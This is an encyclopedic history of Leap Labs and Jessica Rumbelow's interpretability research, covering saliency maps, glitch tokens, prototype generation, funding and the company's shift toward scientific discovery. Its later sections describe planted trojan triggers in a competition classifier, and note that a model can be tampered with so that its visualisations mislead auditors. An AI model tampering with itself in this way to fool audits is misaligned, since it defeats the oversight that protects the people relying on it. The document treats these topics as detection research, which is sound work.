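# Leap Labs: the founding and development of Jessica Rumbelow's interpretability company

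## Rumbelow's research before the company, 2019 to early 2023

Leap Labs (Leap Laboratories in full) is a small London company that Jessica Rumbelow and Jugal Patel founded in 2023. In its launch announcement, the company said it planned to build an "interpretability engine", software that would take in an AI model, ideally with its training data, and return readable explanations of what the model had learned. It later applied the same kind of method to scientific data. Both plans go back to research Rumbelow did before the company existed.

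Interpretability is research that tries to explain what a trained AI model has learned and why it gives the outputs it gives. Some models are simple enough to understand with little or no such research. A linear regression that predicts a patient's risk of death attaches one weight to each input, such as age or immune cell count, and a doctor can read the weights directly. A neural network passes the same inputs through layers of arithmetic in which they interact, so a person can learn little from reading its weights. *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) illustrates the difficulty this causes in medicine with a model that labels a biopsy image malignant, when nobody can tell whether the cause was the shape of the cells or a smudge on the slide.

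Feature visualisation is one way to investigate what a network has learned. The researcher picks some part or output of the network, starts from a random image, and adjusts it step by step until that part or output responds as strongly as possible. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) gives the example of a goldfish detector. If the resulting image shows only water, rather than scales and fins, the model has learned to detect the places where goldfish live instead of the fish themselves. A saliency map, by contrast, is a heat map of a single input, such as a photograph, that marks which parts most affected the model's output.

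The quickest ways of drawing saliency maps use the network's internal state and work only on certain designs. A model-agnostic method makes few or no assumptions about the design. In the strictest version, the researcher only changes the input and records how the output changes. This approach works on anything with an input and an output, but it has usually been slow. In most of her academic work, Rumbelow tried to make this approach faster and then to use it.

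### Tissue slides at St Andrews

According to a Leap Labs recruitment page, Rumbelow was building AI systems for pathology in 2019 when she began to wonder what her models had learned from their training data. She was working at the University of St Andrews on a project funded by the UK's innovation agency through a centre for AI in diagnostics. She published under the name Jessica Cooper during these years. The university lists her 2024 doctoral thesis, *Model agnostic interpretability*, under Rumbelow in its repository and under Cooper in its research portal.

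The study that best shows her aims concerns immune cells in tumours. Pathologists want to count these cells because their number and position help predict how a patient will fare. T cells, one important type, carry a surface protein called CD3, which is usually found with antibodies that glow under the microscope. Staining one slide for several proteins this way takes nine hours and more than $70 in reagents. Hoechst, a blue dye, takes ten minutes and costs pennies, but it binds to DNA in the nucleus and leaves the surface proteins unmarked.

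In *Lymphocyte Classification from Hoechst Stained Slides with Deep Learning*, Cooper, Um and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network could identify cells carrying CD3 from the blue Hoechst dye alone. They imaged thirty cancer slides with both the Hoechst and CD3 stains, used the CD3 images to label each cell, and trained an image classifier on only the Hoechst images. The training and validation slides came from lung and colon cancers. The classifier was then tested on 690,662 cell images from kidney cancers and was right 80.5% of the time. Half of those cells carried CD3, so guessing would have scored 50%.

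An earlier preprint, *Hoechst Is All You Need* (Cooper, Um and colleagues, 2021), reported precision and recall above 90% for three proteins, including CD3. The journal version reports about 80% for one protein and does not explain the difference. The later figure is safer to rely on because the journal version describes the test in full and includes a cancer type absent from the model's training data.

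Even 80% was surprising, because pathologists did not think the blue dye held this information. Size and shape did not explain the result, even though CD3 cells tend to be smaller. When the team trained other models only on measurements of the nucleus, such as area and circularity, those models did no better than chance. Halving the magnification, which keeps the relative sizes but blurs the fine detail, made the image classifier much worse. The signal therefore had to lie in the fine detail, and the team needed a sharp saliency map to find out where.

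### Hierarchical Perturbation

The simplest model-agnostic saliency map comes from covering up a patch of the image, running the model again, and noting how far its confidence falls. Move the patch along and repeat until the whole image has had its turn. This costs one run of the model per position, and the researcher must guess the right patch size beforehand. RISE, a well-known alternative, covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages the results. Hierarchical Perturbation, or HiPe, rests on the observation that most of these runs go to regions that make no difference. It works as follows:

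1. Lay a coarse grid over the image and take every window two cells wide and two cells high, so that neighbouring windows overlap by half. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels the grid is 8 by 8, which gives 49 windows.
2. For each window, replace the pixels with their average, run the model, and measure the fall in its score for the class of interest. Add the fall to the saliency map at that place, and ignore any rise.
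3. Set a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest values now on the map.
4. Double the fineness of the grid and repeat, but only with windows that touch an area at or above the threshold. Stop when the windows reach the minimum size, 4 by 4 pixels, or when nothing passes.

The search uses the halfway point (the "mid-range") because one very bright spot raises it far more than the mean. When a single small region matters, the search therefore drops nearly everything else at once.

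In a simplified example without overlapping windows, only one 4-by-4 square of a 64-by-64-pixel image affects the output. An exhaustive search at that scale covers each of the 256 squares in turn, with one model call each. A hierarchical search might start with sixteen 16-by-16 blocks. If only the block containing the square passes the threshold, the search tests that block's four quarters, then the four quarters of the one that passes, for a total of 16 + 4 + 4 = 24 calls. The real algorithm needs more, because its windows overlap and its map carries scores forward from earlier rounds. If every part of the image matters, the hierarchical search takes 16 + 64 + 256 = 336 calls, more than the exhaustive search. Rumbelow made the same point in a later forum comment about using HiPe on text. She said the worst case would take four or more times as much computation as covering tokens one by one,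 but that this was rare with a sensible threshold.

On standard photographs the saving was large. Cooper and colleagues tested HiPe on two public image collections; the results for the larger one, COCO, are these:

| Method | Needs access to the model's internals | Pointing game (%) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPe | No | 54.6 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
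| RISE | No | 55.6 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 25.87 |
| Extremal Perturbation | No | 55.7 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 53.4 |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | 57.3 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The pointing game checks whether the brightest point of the map falls on the object. The team included it with some reluctance, because it assumes that a good model uses the same parts of an image as a person would. A model might reasonably recognise a fridge partly by the microwave next to it, and a map that showed this accurately would lose points. Insertion and deletion avoid this assumption by adding or removing pixels in order of salience and tracking the model's confidence.

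The paper's claim of a speed-up of more than 20 times holds against both model-agnostic rivals at their default settings. Either rival could run faster with fewer masks or iterations, but its map would be noisier. The claim of "competitive or superior quality" is fair if the emphasis is on "competitive", since HiPe did best on insertion but worse than RISE on deletion and slightly worse than both rivals on the pointing game. Grad-CAM is about thirty times faster than HiPe, but it needs access to the network's internals. As the paper acknowledges, HiPe covers one place at a time, so it misses cases where two distant features have a much larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. *Believe the HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2022) appeared in the journal *Pattern Recognition*.

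HiPe's saliency maps of the CD3 cells had tiny bright spots clustered inside the nucleus, while the cell's outer edge stayed dark. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the classifier relied on the texture of the chromatin, the packed DNA that the blue dye stains, and that nobody had previously known this texture to predict CD3. The conclusion fits the magnification test. The discovery is incomplete, though, because a saliency map shows only location, and the paper does not describe which texture marks a T cell or report that a pathologist learned to see it. Leap Labs later used this kind of result to argue for bringing interpretability to science.

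The thesis, for which St Andrews awarded the doctorate in December 2024, adds two methods to HiPe. Centroid Maximisation adapts feature visualisation to segmentation models, which label each pixel instead of the whole image. The Proxy Model Test addresses a problem found throughout the field, that when two saliency maps disagree, there is no known right answer to check them against. The HiPe paper had already used a check of this kind. It replaced the network with a function that adds up its inputs, so that the true importance of each input was known, and compared the maps with those values. A second pathology study in the thesis uses saliency maps from models trained on much coarser labels to outline regions pixel by pixel. Rumbelow worked on a related problem with Mohammadi, Cooper and colleagues in *Weakly supervised learning and interpretability for endometrial whole slide image diagnosis*,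 where the training labels applied to entire slides.

### SERI MATS and the glitch tokens

By the winter of 2022–23 Rumbelow was at SERI MATS (now MATS), a training programme that pairs new AI alignment researchers with mentors. There she and Matthew Watkins tried to adapt feature visualisation from images to language models by choosing an output and searching for the prompt that made it most likely. A staff-directory profile, The Org's *Jessica Rumbelow*, also lists undated roles at the start-up Aligned AI and at AI Safety Camp, a research programme.

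This is harder with text than with images. A pixel can get slightly brighter, but a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and nothing lies halfway between two tokens. But the model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that acts as a position in space, and positions can shift by small amounts. Rumbelow explained in a comment that the pair started from sensible positions, such as points near the target output, and used gradient descent to raise the probability of the target. They kept every embedding at length 1 and penalized distance from the nearest real token, so that the search would end on something a person could type. The pair called the method model-agnostic. It assumes little about the architecture, but it is model-agnostic in a looser sense than HiPe because it needs the model's gradients and embeddings.

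The search depends on related tokens lying close together, so the pair checked this with k-means clustering, which sorts points into groups around central positions. Most groups made sense. But when they looked up the token nearest to the centre of each group, expecting a typical member, the same few strange strings kept appearing: "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These tokens lay close to the average position of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The pair had first guessed, wrongly, that they lay closest to the origin of the space.

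A web search explained little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about the strings, which it could not repeat. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it returned "distribute", and for "TheNitromeFan" it returned "182". An older GPT-3 model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions gave evasions, unrelated words spelled out letter by letter, and insults ("You're a jerk"). Some prompts gave different replies on different runs even at temperature zero, which should always give the same reply. To count these tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins tested the whole vocabulary with prompts to repeat each string. They found 374 problem tokens, and judged about 133 of them "truly weird" and the rest merely confused. The confused ones were mostly word fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics".

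They published in early February 2023, and by 14 February ChatGPT appeared to have been fixed. A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), reported controlled tests on smaller models. Given three examples of correct repetition, the open model GPT-J repeated 17 of 85 glitch tokens, compared with 100 of 100 ordinary words. The follow-up also weakened the simple geometric account. In the largest GPT-2 model, the glitch tokens were as far as possible from the average position, and that model repeated them best, at 43 of 85.

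Rumbelow and Watkins proposed that the cause was a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the models. OpenAI had built the vocabulary from scraped web pages, which seem to have included shop back-ends, game logs and Reddit threads, and a name that recurs often enough there gets its own token. The training text was more carefully selected, so a token could be in the vocabulary but almost never appear in training, which would leave the model with no learned response to it. Rumbelow and Watkins called this a partial explanation and admitted they had no good argument for why such tokens should cluster near the centre.

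### Later research on glitch tokens

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) supports this explanation. Land and Bartolo built automatic detectors for under-trained tokens and checked them on OLMo, a model for which they could count how often each token occurred in the training data. The detectors' scores correlated closely with those counts. They found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, and most often where developers had borrowed a vocabulary and trained on different text. GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's vocabulary, had 200 confirmed cases, including SolidGoldMagikarp, while GPT-NeoX, whose vocabulary and training text came from the same dataset, had ten. They mainly recommend building the vocabulary from text that resembles the training data and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run.

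In a comment under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, a reader argued that the clustering of the tokens' embeddings was an artefact of how GPT-2 was trained. The reader pointed out that GPT-2 uses the same embedding table to read tokens and to predict them, so training keeps adjusting the embedding of a token that never occurs to make the token less likely to be predicted. Land and Bartolo add that in models with separate tables, the input embedding of an unseen token either shrinks towards zero or stays near its starting value. Both accounts explain why unseen tokens would cluster, but the location of the cluster depends on the details of training.

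EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* described how the strange replies survived further training, so they could be used to identify the base models behind several of OpenAI's instruction-following models. *AnomaLLMy* (2024) extended the search for anomalous tokens to GPT-4. More immediately, Rumbelow's research brought her attention and the grant that let her start a company.

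## Founding, team and funding from 2023

Rumbelow and Watkins published their glitch-token research in early February 2023. Later that month, on 23 February, Leap Laboratories Ltd was registered on the British companies register as number 14684701. CorpSignals' *Leap Laboratories Ltd*, a third-party copy of the register data, lists one director and one owner, both individuals living in the UK, but doesn't name them. The match with Rumbelow's company therefore rests on the name, city and date, which together leave little doubt.

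In its launch announcement, Leap Labs called itself a for-profit company incorporated in the US, but no US filing has been found. Start-ups that hope for American investors often set up a US parent company and employ their British staff through a subsidiary. That arrangement would fit the known facts, but it is a guess.

On its recruitment page, Leap Labs describes Rumbelow securing funding and then founding the company with Jugal Patel. But the earliest grant with a known date came slightly after the company was registered in Britain. *April 2023*, a report on the grants of the charitable Long-Term Future Fund (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives the decision date as March. Registering a British company takes only a form and a small fee, so Leap Labs was probably registered first and funded afterwards. The launch announcement, which ended with an appeal for funding and investment,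 had probably appeared by 8 April 2023, because a post about SERI MATS with that date links to it.

### The plan at launch

Leap Labs announced its interpretability engine while still building it. The company planned to combine several model-agnostic methods into one system, and it set two rules for the research.

One rule was that methods should be reproducible and general. A method should give the same answer whatever random numbers it starts from, and it should assume as little as possible about the model's design or the type of data. HiPe was already reproducible because its search, unlike that of RISE, involves no random choices. Leap Labs wanted general methods because it expected AI to keep changing. It said it was building for "next year's models", and a method tied to one architecture loses its value when developers move to another.

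The other rule was against unexplained heuristics. Every method has settings to choose, such as the smallest window in HiPe's search, and researchers often keep whatever value works. Leap Labs wanted a theoretical reason for each choice. It was especially critical of adjusting a method until its output looks sensible to people, which can hide cases where a model relies on something unexpected. The rule is hard to follow, though, because without a known right answer nobody can easily prove that one setting is better than another.

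The company also listed five aims:

- **Growing interpretability and AI safety in the real world.** Leap Labs planned to expand quickly and to hire and train researchers. It argued that the field needed jobs for alignment researchers nearly as much as it needed the researchers.
- **Slowing potentially dangerous general-purpose systems.** The means was public red-teaming, in which researchers openly attack a system to expose its faults. The company hoped that showing how fragile these systems were would encourage caution.
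- **Speeding up useful narrow-domain systems.** These are AI models trained for one limited task or dataset. Leap Labs was mainly thinking of science, which it called an "important side quest".
- **Shaping regulation.** The company expected governments and businesses to start auditing powerful models, at the very least for bias, and wanted those audits to rest on its own methods.
- **Making interpretability standard.** Leap Labs ultimately wanted a safety-focused interpretability system in the development process of every leading AI lab.

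Slowing down the leading labs conflicts somewhat with supplying them. Leap Labs would have had to embarrass these companies in public and then persuade them to install its software. Computer security firms manage something similar when they publish flaws in products and also sell services to the manufacturers, but Leap Labs did not explain how it would do both.

### Questions from readers

Leap Labs posted the announcement on forums where many readers follow AI safety. One reader thought the project well worth funding as charity but asked how a for-profit company would earn money from it. Rumbelow replied that the company would most likely sell access through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software use the engine over the internet. Selected researchers might get free or cheaper access. Alternatively, the company could publish all its code and charge for a hosted version with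 technical support. When another reader asked about the licence, Rumbelow gave the same two options and said discussions were continuing.

A reader also asked whether Leap Labs had considered becoming a public benefit corporation, an American legal form in which directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. This gives the company's mission some legal protection after it takes on investors. Rumbelow answered, "We're looking into it!" It is unclear what the company decided.

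A reader worried that the company's research principles could justify work that looked like safety research but made AI more powerful, and asked what processes were in place to prevent this. Rumbelow accepted that understanding a model better may also help people improve it. She thought the safety benefits outweighed the risk because most improvements would apply to only one model. Interpretability might reveal, for instance, that a model was biased in one subject and needed more varied training data there, but it was much less likely to reveal a change that would improve every model of that kind. She said she was thinking about the problem a lot and would welcome further input.

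Research on glitch tokens, including her own, offers evidence for and against her argument. ChatGPT appeared to have been fixed within about two weeks of the glitch-token post, which is the sort of narrow repair she had in mind. But Land and Bartolo's later research on the same fault gave any developer general advice on how to build a vocabulary. Her argument is also hard to reconcile with the aim of reaching every leading lab, since small repairs to the most capable models could still add up. She left part of the question unanswered, as she did not name any process for deciding which results to withhold.

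Other readers supported the commercial plan on safety grounds. One argued that interpretability could help with very advanced AI only if companies were already using and stress-testing it long before such AI arrived. Another welcomed the interest in regulation, which they thought interpretability researchers neglected. This reader argued that early work on precedents and institutions mattered because governments move slowly, but objected to the plan to speed up AI for science.

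### Founders and staff

Rumbelow became chief executive and Patel chief operating officer. According to The Org's *Jugal Patel*, a third-party profile, Patel studied business and finance at San Francisco State University and later served as operations lead and chief of staff at Balance.io, which raised $3 million with Patel's help. Patel also co-founded Mu Methods, which raised $130,000 in grants, and joined Leap Labs in March 2023.

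The Org lists Patel in San Francisco, so the company had a presence in both the UK and the US from early on. The company's recruitment page, written when it had four staff, lists vacancies in London and San Francisco and mentions a London office where people worked together at least three days a week. A photograph on the page shows Patel demonstrating the company's interpretability dashboard at a software firm in San Francisco.

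Leap Labs had space at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre that opened in September 2023 to support individual researchers and small organisations. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who ran the centre, listed its occupants as including Leap Labs, Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, and several training programmes. Rumbelow sat on the centre's advisory board. The British company's registered office was at Development House in central London until January 2026, when it moved to another London address. A registered office is a legal address for official post, and staff may have worked elsewhere.

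Robbie McCorkell joined as founding engineer and had become chief technology officer by the time of AI Conference's *Jugal Patel*, an undated profile of the company for a start-up contest. He had more than ten years' experience leading engineering teams. Zohreh Shams, who has a doctorate in artificial intelligence and an industrial fellowship at Cambridge, was by then chief scientific officer.

The team had grown by 2025, when *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues) listed nine authors, all with Leap Laboratories in London as their affiliation. Four are the leaders already mentioned: Rumbelow, Patel, McCorkell and Shams. The other five are Jack Foxabbott (the contact for the paper), Arush Tagade, Andrew Cusick, Leo McKee-Reid and Jamie Rumbelow.

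The paper has nine authors, but CorpSignals lists only three employees for the British company, whose latest accounts run to the end of February 2025, about four months before the paper. Some of the nine may have been contractors or had contracts with an American company, and others may have joined after the accounts closed. Leap Labs was still very small in any case, and The Org lists it as having one to ten employees.

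### Grants and investment

Leap Labs has four publicly reported funders. The Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, have both published their grants. Extruct's *Leap Laboratories Analysis*, an entry in a commercial company database, is the only source for the size of the venture investment.

| Funder | Amount | Date | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | $195,000 | Decided March 2023, awarded 14 April 2023 | One year of seed funding for a new interpretability research organisation | Strong: the fund's own report |
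| Open Philanthropy | $230,000 | Unclear | Research on interpretability, particularly model-agnostic methods | Strong: the funder's own notice |
| Speedinvest | $3 million | Unclear | Seed round | Good for the connection, weak for the amount |
| Ride Home AI Fund | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |

The Long-Term Future Fund's grant was large for the fund, which paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. The fund had also become more selective at the end of 2022 because money was scarcer, so Rumbelow's application had to meet a higher standard than most others in that period.

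Matthew Gray, who evaluated the application for the fund, was mainly impressed by the glitch-token research. Gray also thought that trends in AI development required model-agnostic methods, and that interpretability research had the advantage of being easy to verify and replicate. The glitch-token findings were easier to verify and replicate than saliency maps, since anyone could type a token into ChatGPT and see what happened.

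The date of 14 April comes from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose grantmaking team had made the award under the Long-Term Future Fund. Its page describes the same $195,000, so both listings refer to one grant. The page wrongly credits Rumbelow with a PhD, when by the company's own account she had finished only "most of" one. It also gives her collaborator's name as Chris Watkins instead of Matthew Watkins, though Bergal and colleagues name him correctly.

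Open Philanthropy based its grant mainly on the recommendation of an unnamed outside technical adviser. The two grants were not fully independent, because Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, and Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, also worked for Open Philanthropy. The fund had also given SERI MATS $316,000 in June 2022, a few months before Rumbelow joined the programme and did the research that impressed Gray. Much of the company's early support therefore came from a small group of connected funders who already knew this kind of work.

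Speedinvest, a European venture capital firm, almost certainly has some connection with Leap Labs. It lists the company on its job board for companies in its network, and MATS describes Leap as "VC-funded". The reported $3 million is much less certain. Extruct dates the round to 1 January 2023, before the British company existed and before Rumbelow had published the glitch token findings. Leap Labs was also still seeking investors in its launch announcement. Databases often use 1 January when only the year is known, and here even the year may be wrong. An image on the company's recruitment page has "September Raise Deck" in its file name, which suggests a fundraising effort one September but doesn't show the year or the outcome.

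CorpSignals, which warns that its figures may be inaccurate, lists the British company's last reported current assets, including cash, as £26,860. If $3 million went into the British company, the company had spent nearly all of it by the date of those accounts. The money may instead have gone to an American parent company, whose accounts would be separate.

The Ride Home AI Fund is another reported investor, but the amount and date of its investment are not known. There are no known funding rounds from 2025 or 2026. Income from customers seems to have been slow to arrive, since the company was still negotiating its first industry pilot project at the time of its AI Conference profile.

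### Charitable money in a for-profit company

The two charitable funders described their grants as support for research, and neither mentioned receiving shares or expecting repayment. But Rumbelow's application included a business plan. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's summary, the new organisation would automate interpretability for many kinds of model, and the resulting commercial applications would pay for long-term research. The launch announcement made a similar case for a for-profit company, which would grow quickly and create jobs for safety researchers.

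The Long-Term Future Fund had made a similar grant in February 2022, when it gave $200,000 to the founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting platform, before they had decided whether to run it for profit. They chose to run it for profit. In 2023 Linchuan Zhang, who had evaluated the grant, was still broadly glad of it, though less sure of its value. Zhang had supported it more because of the founders than the product. Gray's reasons for funding Leap Labs were similar. The main one was Rumbelow's past research, and none concerned customers or revenue.

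None of the funders explained what should happen if the research that paid best stopped being the most important for AI safety. The reader who asked about a public benefit corporation had raised this problem at the launch. The published grant descriptions include no conditions on the company's later direction, and the Long-Term Future Fund's money was meant to last only a year.

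## From explaining models to studying data, 2023 to 2024

In September 2023, about six months after the Long-Term Future Fund approved its grant, Leap Labs released a software library and a research paper. Both dealt with image classifiers, models that sort pictures into fixed categories such as "goldfish" or "flute". Within a year, the company was describing its business as speeding up scientific discovery.

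### Prototype Generation

The paper's method is a kind of feature visualisation. For each category, a classifier calculates a raw score called a logit, and it picks the category with the highest one. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, define a prototype as an image that raises one category's logit as far as possible while keeping the network's internal activity close to what real photographs produce. The method works as follows:

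1. Fill an image of 224 by 224 pixels with random colours.
2. Adjust the pixels until the classifier gives every category about the same chance, so that the starting image favours none of them.
3. Resize, rotate and shift the image at random, then run the classifier on it.
4. Adjust the pixels to raise the chosen category's logit, with a penalty for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several hundred times.

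Without the random changes and the penalty, the search tends to produce images that look like static to people, though the classifier labels them with confidence. The method needs only the model, with no photographs. It uses the model's gradients, however, so it is model-agnostic only in the same loose sense as the search that found the glitch tokens.

Earlier that year, Robert Geirhos and colleagues had raised a serious objection to feature visualisation. They showed that the artificial images it produces activate a network's inner layers differently from real photographs of the same thing, even when the network's final answer is the same. Such an image might reveal little about how the model handles real photographs. Their measure, path similarity, ranks the units in each layer by how strongly they respond to each of two inputs, then compares the two rankings. Identical rankings score 1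 and unrelated rankings score 0.

Tagade and Rumbelow used this measure on two well-known classifiers, ResNet-18 and InceptionV1. They chose 11 random categories from ImageNet, a large public photo collection, and averaged each network's responses to 100 photographs per category. They then measured how closely prototypes and single photographs matched that average:

| Input | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
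|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph from the same category | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph from another category | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On a second measure, which also accounts for the strength of the responses, the prototypes were closer to the average than typical photographs were in 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 layers of InceptionV1. Three images made with the older method of Chris Olah and colleagues had path similarities of 0.22 to 0.33, compared with 0.53 to 0.61 for prototypes of the same categories.

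These results are evidence against the claim that feature visualisation always produces unnatural activity. Prototypes probably beat real photographs because they combine features that many photographs share, so they should land near the average. A single photograph of a flute, for example, has its own background and angle. The prototypes' lead is also small compared with the reported spread of about 0.06.

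The test is somewhat circular. Tagade and Rumbelow tried 125 combinations of resizing, rotating and shifting and kept the one with the highest path similarity, so they partly tuned the method to the measure they later used to evaluate it. However, they tuned it only on ResNet-18's goldfish category, which was not among the 11 test categories, and the result also held on InceptionV1.

Geirhos and colleagues also pointed out that someone can alter a network so that its visualisations mislead while its decisions stay the same. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that they do not address this objection. It matters for the regulatory audits Leap Labs hoped to support, because a developer with something to hide could tamper with the model before an audit.

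### What the prototypes exposed

Tagade and Rumbelow also used prototypes to predict a model's mistakes. ResNet-18's prototype of an academic gown prominently showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the model would recognise gowns less often on darker-skinned people. They collected 50 web images of lighter-skinned people in gowns and 50 of darker-skinned people in gowns. The model was right on 72.5% of the images of lighter-skinned people and 60% of the images of darker-skinned people.

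The prototype of a mortarboard, the flat cap worn at graduations, had a much fainter face. This suggested that the model would mistake a mortarboard for a gown when a face was also in the picture. Accuracy fell from 92.3% on pictures of mortarboards without faces to 70.5% on those with faces. The average probability the model gave to "academic gown" rose from 5% to 25%, even though none of the pictures contained a gown.

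The mortarboard result is more convincing because the gap is larger, although the paper gives no sample size for it. With 50 images per group, chance could easily produce the skin-colour gap. The reported count must also be slightly wrong, since 72.5% of 50 is not a whole number. But the prediction has separate support, because Tagade and Rumbelow checked ImageNet's training photographs and found too many light-skinned people.

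A competition provided a harder test with known answers. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier with 16 trojans, hidden faults that researchers had planted. One made the model answer "lawn mower" when a spoon was in the picture. The organisers kept the triggers for four of the trojans secret and asked entrants to find them by any means. Tagade and Rumbelow found the spoon, the carrot and the chair, but guessed a Christmas tree when the fourth trigger was a potted plant. Of the other four entries, two found all four triggers, one found three and one found only the spoon.

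When they maximised the score for a category such as "lawn mower", its strong, ordinary features tended to hide the planted one. They therefore switched to an objective based on cosine similarity and generated several prototypes at once, with a reward for variety. Even then the ordinary features often dominated, and the researchers warned that the method might be hard to use for finding trojans at scale. That is a weakness in a safety tool, since an auditor is often looking for rare behaviour.

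### The library and dashboard

The library, leap-ie, first appeared on 7 September 2023, three weeks before Tagade and Rumbelow posted their paper. Users gave it an image classifier and viewed the results in a notebook or on a web dashboard. The library required a key from the company's web app, which fits Rumbelow's plan to sell access to the engine.

Besides prototypes, the library reported "entanglement", the extent to which categories shared features in the model. In its documentation, Leap Labs gave the example of cats and dogs, which both have fur. Entanglement between categories that should have little in common could warn the user of likely mistakes. A third function, feature isolation, highlighted the shared features. It could also mark the parts of a user's own picture that led to a prediction, much as a saliency map does.

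By the last version, 0.3.2, the library could load models directly from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Socket's *leap-ie*, a copy of the documentation for that version, also lists HiPe, Rumbelow's saliency method from St Andrews, as an option. But the library still supported only image classifiers, far short of the "universal" engine in the launch announcement.

It also required the kind of adjustment the company had criticised at launch. Users had to choose how heavily to penalise fine detail, and the documentation advised them to lower the penalty if prototypes looked blurry and raise it if they looked noisy. Leap Labs said the right value was hard to predict and compared the process to focusing binoculars.

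Leap Labs does not appear to have named any customer for the library. The dashboard demonstration took place at MindsDB, but that does not mean MindsDB was a customer.

### When the focus changed

The earliest dated statement of the new focus is from August 2024, when the company's research and engineering team wrote in *Why did ChatGPT say that?* (2024) that it used interpretability "to accelerate scientific discovery from data". The post introduced PIZZA, a free library with a different purpose. PIZZA estimates how much each word of a prompt affects a language model's reply by removing or replacing words and measuring the change. It can do this one word at a time or with HiPe, and it works on closed models such as GPT-4 because it needs only their inputs and outputs.

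In the post's example, Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", and GPT-3.5 has to say in one word what John, who comes in later, thinks is in the box. The model answered incorrectly. PIZZA showed that the instruction to answer in one word strongly affected the response, and the model did better when the team changed that instruction. The team suggested that unusual patterns of this kind might reveal deception or messages hidden in ordinary text, but had not tested this. The company therefore continued some safety research after it had begun to describe itself differently.

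Job advertisements are harder to date. An archive date shows only that a page existed by that day, and the page may be much older. Leap Labs' *ML Engineer*, for example, sought someone to rebuild the Python library "from the ground up", and had already closed to applicants when an archive copied it in December 2024. The main documents are:

| Document | Written | Archived | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
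| Launch announcement | Early 2023 | Not needed | Interpretability engine, with science as a "side quest" |
| Company story, Leap Labs | Unknown | By 3 May 2024 | Using interpretability to unlock AI's promise safely |
| PIZZA post | August 2024 | Not needed | Scientific discovery from data |
| Research job, Leap Labs | Unknown | 8 September 2024 | Scientific discovery from data |
| ML engineer job | Unknown | December 2024 | Interpretability for "safe and beneficial AI" |
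| Interpretability research job, Leap Labs | Unknown | March 2026 | Interpretability for "safe and beneficial AI" |

The two advertisements about safe AI were archived later than the material about science, but they were probably written earlier and stayed online, so they probably don't mark a return to AI safety. By December 2024, the job board of Speedinvest, an investor in Leap Labs, described the company's product as data exploration tools for scientific research.

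The library's release history suggests that the change was under way in the first half of 2024. The piwheels page for *leap-ie* lists 33 versions from the last four months of 2023 but only seven from 2024, the last on 4 June. This is weak evidence, because a maturing library also needs fewer releases. The safest conclusion is that the company had changed its focus by August 2024, probably some months earlier.

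The founders have not publicly explained why Leap Labs changed its product. In its AI Conference profile, the company explained only why its first customers would be in agricultural biology and materials science. It described agricultural biology as a large market and an easier way into pharmaceuticals, because the data were similar and some large companies worked in both. It said materials science could serve many industries, beginning with energy.

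Rumbelow's post *Scientific Discovery in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a personal motive, which is that she saw the real promise of AI as much faster science, leading to better medicine and far longer lives. Low demand may also have mattered. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) observed that interpretability research had produced few tools that people used to make leading AI systems safer. If so, the engine probably had a small market, though nobody at Leap Labs has publicly said that this drove the decision.

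### Checking a model and learning from it

The same kind of method could serve the new focus. For example, a model that diagnoses cancer from slides might have a prototype that shows the laboratory's markings. The developer has then found a fault, because the markings have nothing to do with the disease. If the prototype instead shows a cell texture that no pathologist has linked to cancer, the developer may have found something new about cancer. *Prototype Generation* had already mentioned this second use in 2023 and proposed applying the method to tabular data, the rows and columns in which scientists often store measurements.

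Learning about the world from a model requires stronger evidence than checking the model for faults. A reader of Rumbelow's 2025 post pointed out that such learning assumes both that the interpretation describes the model accurately and that the model describes the world accurately. The reader thought the first assumption was almost certainly false and the second probably false. Checking for faults requires only the first, since the aim is to find where the model is wrong about the world.

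The prototype correctly pointed to a pattern in ImageNet, which had too many light-skinned people in academic gowns. But a researcher who took this pattern for a fact about gowns would have been badly wrong. The reader recommended testing such methods on artificial data with known patterns, and adding fake variables that could not have caused the outcome to see whether the methods picked them out.

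### The argument over AI for science

Readers had questioned the scientific aim as soon as Leap Labs announced it in 2023. One saw no clear reason for it and thought it might do harm. The reader argued that basic insights into AI can help make it more powerful as well as safer, and that either effect could be very large. They said presenting such research as safety work might therefore be "safety washing", but made the same criticism of much alignment research, including their own.

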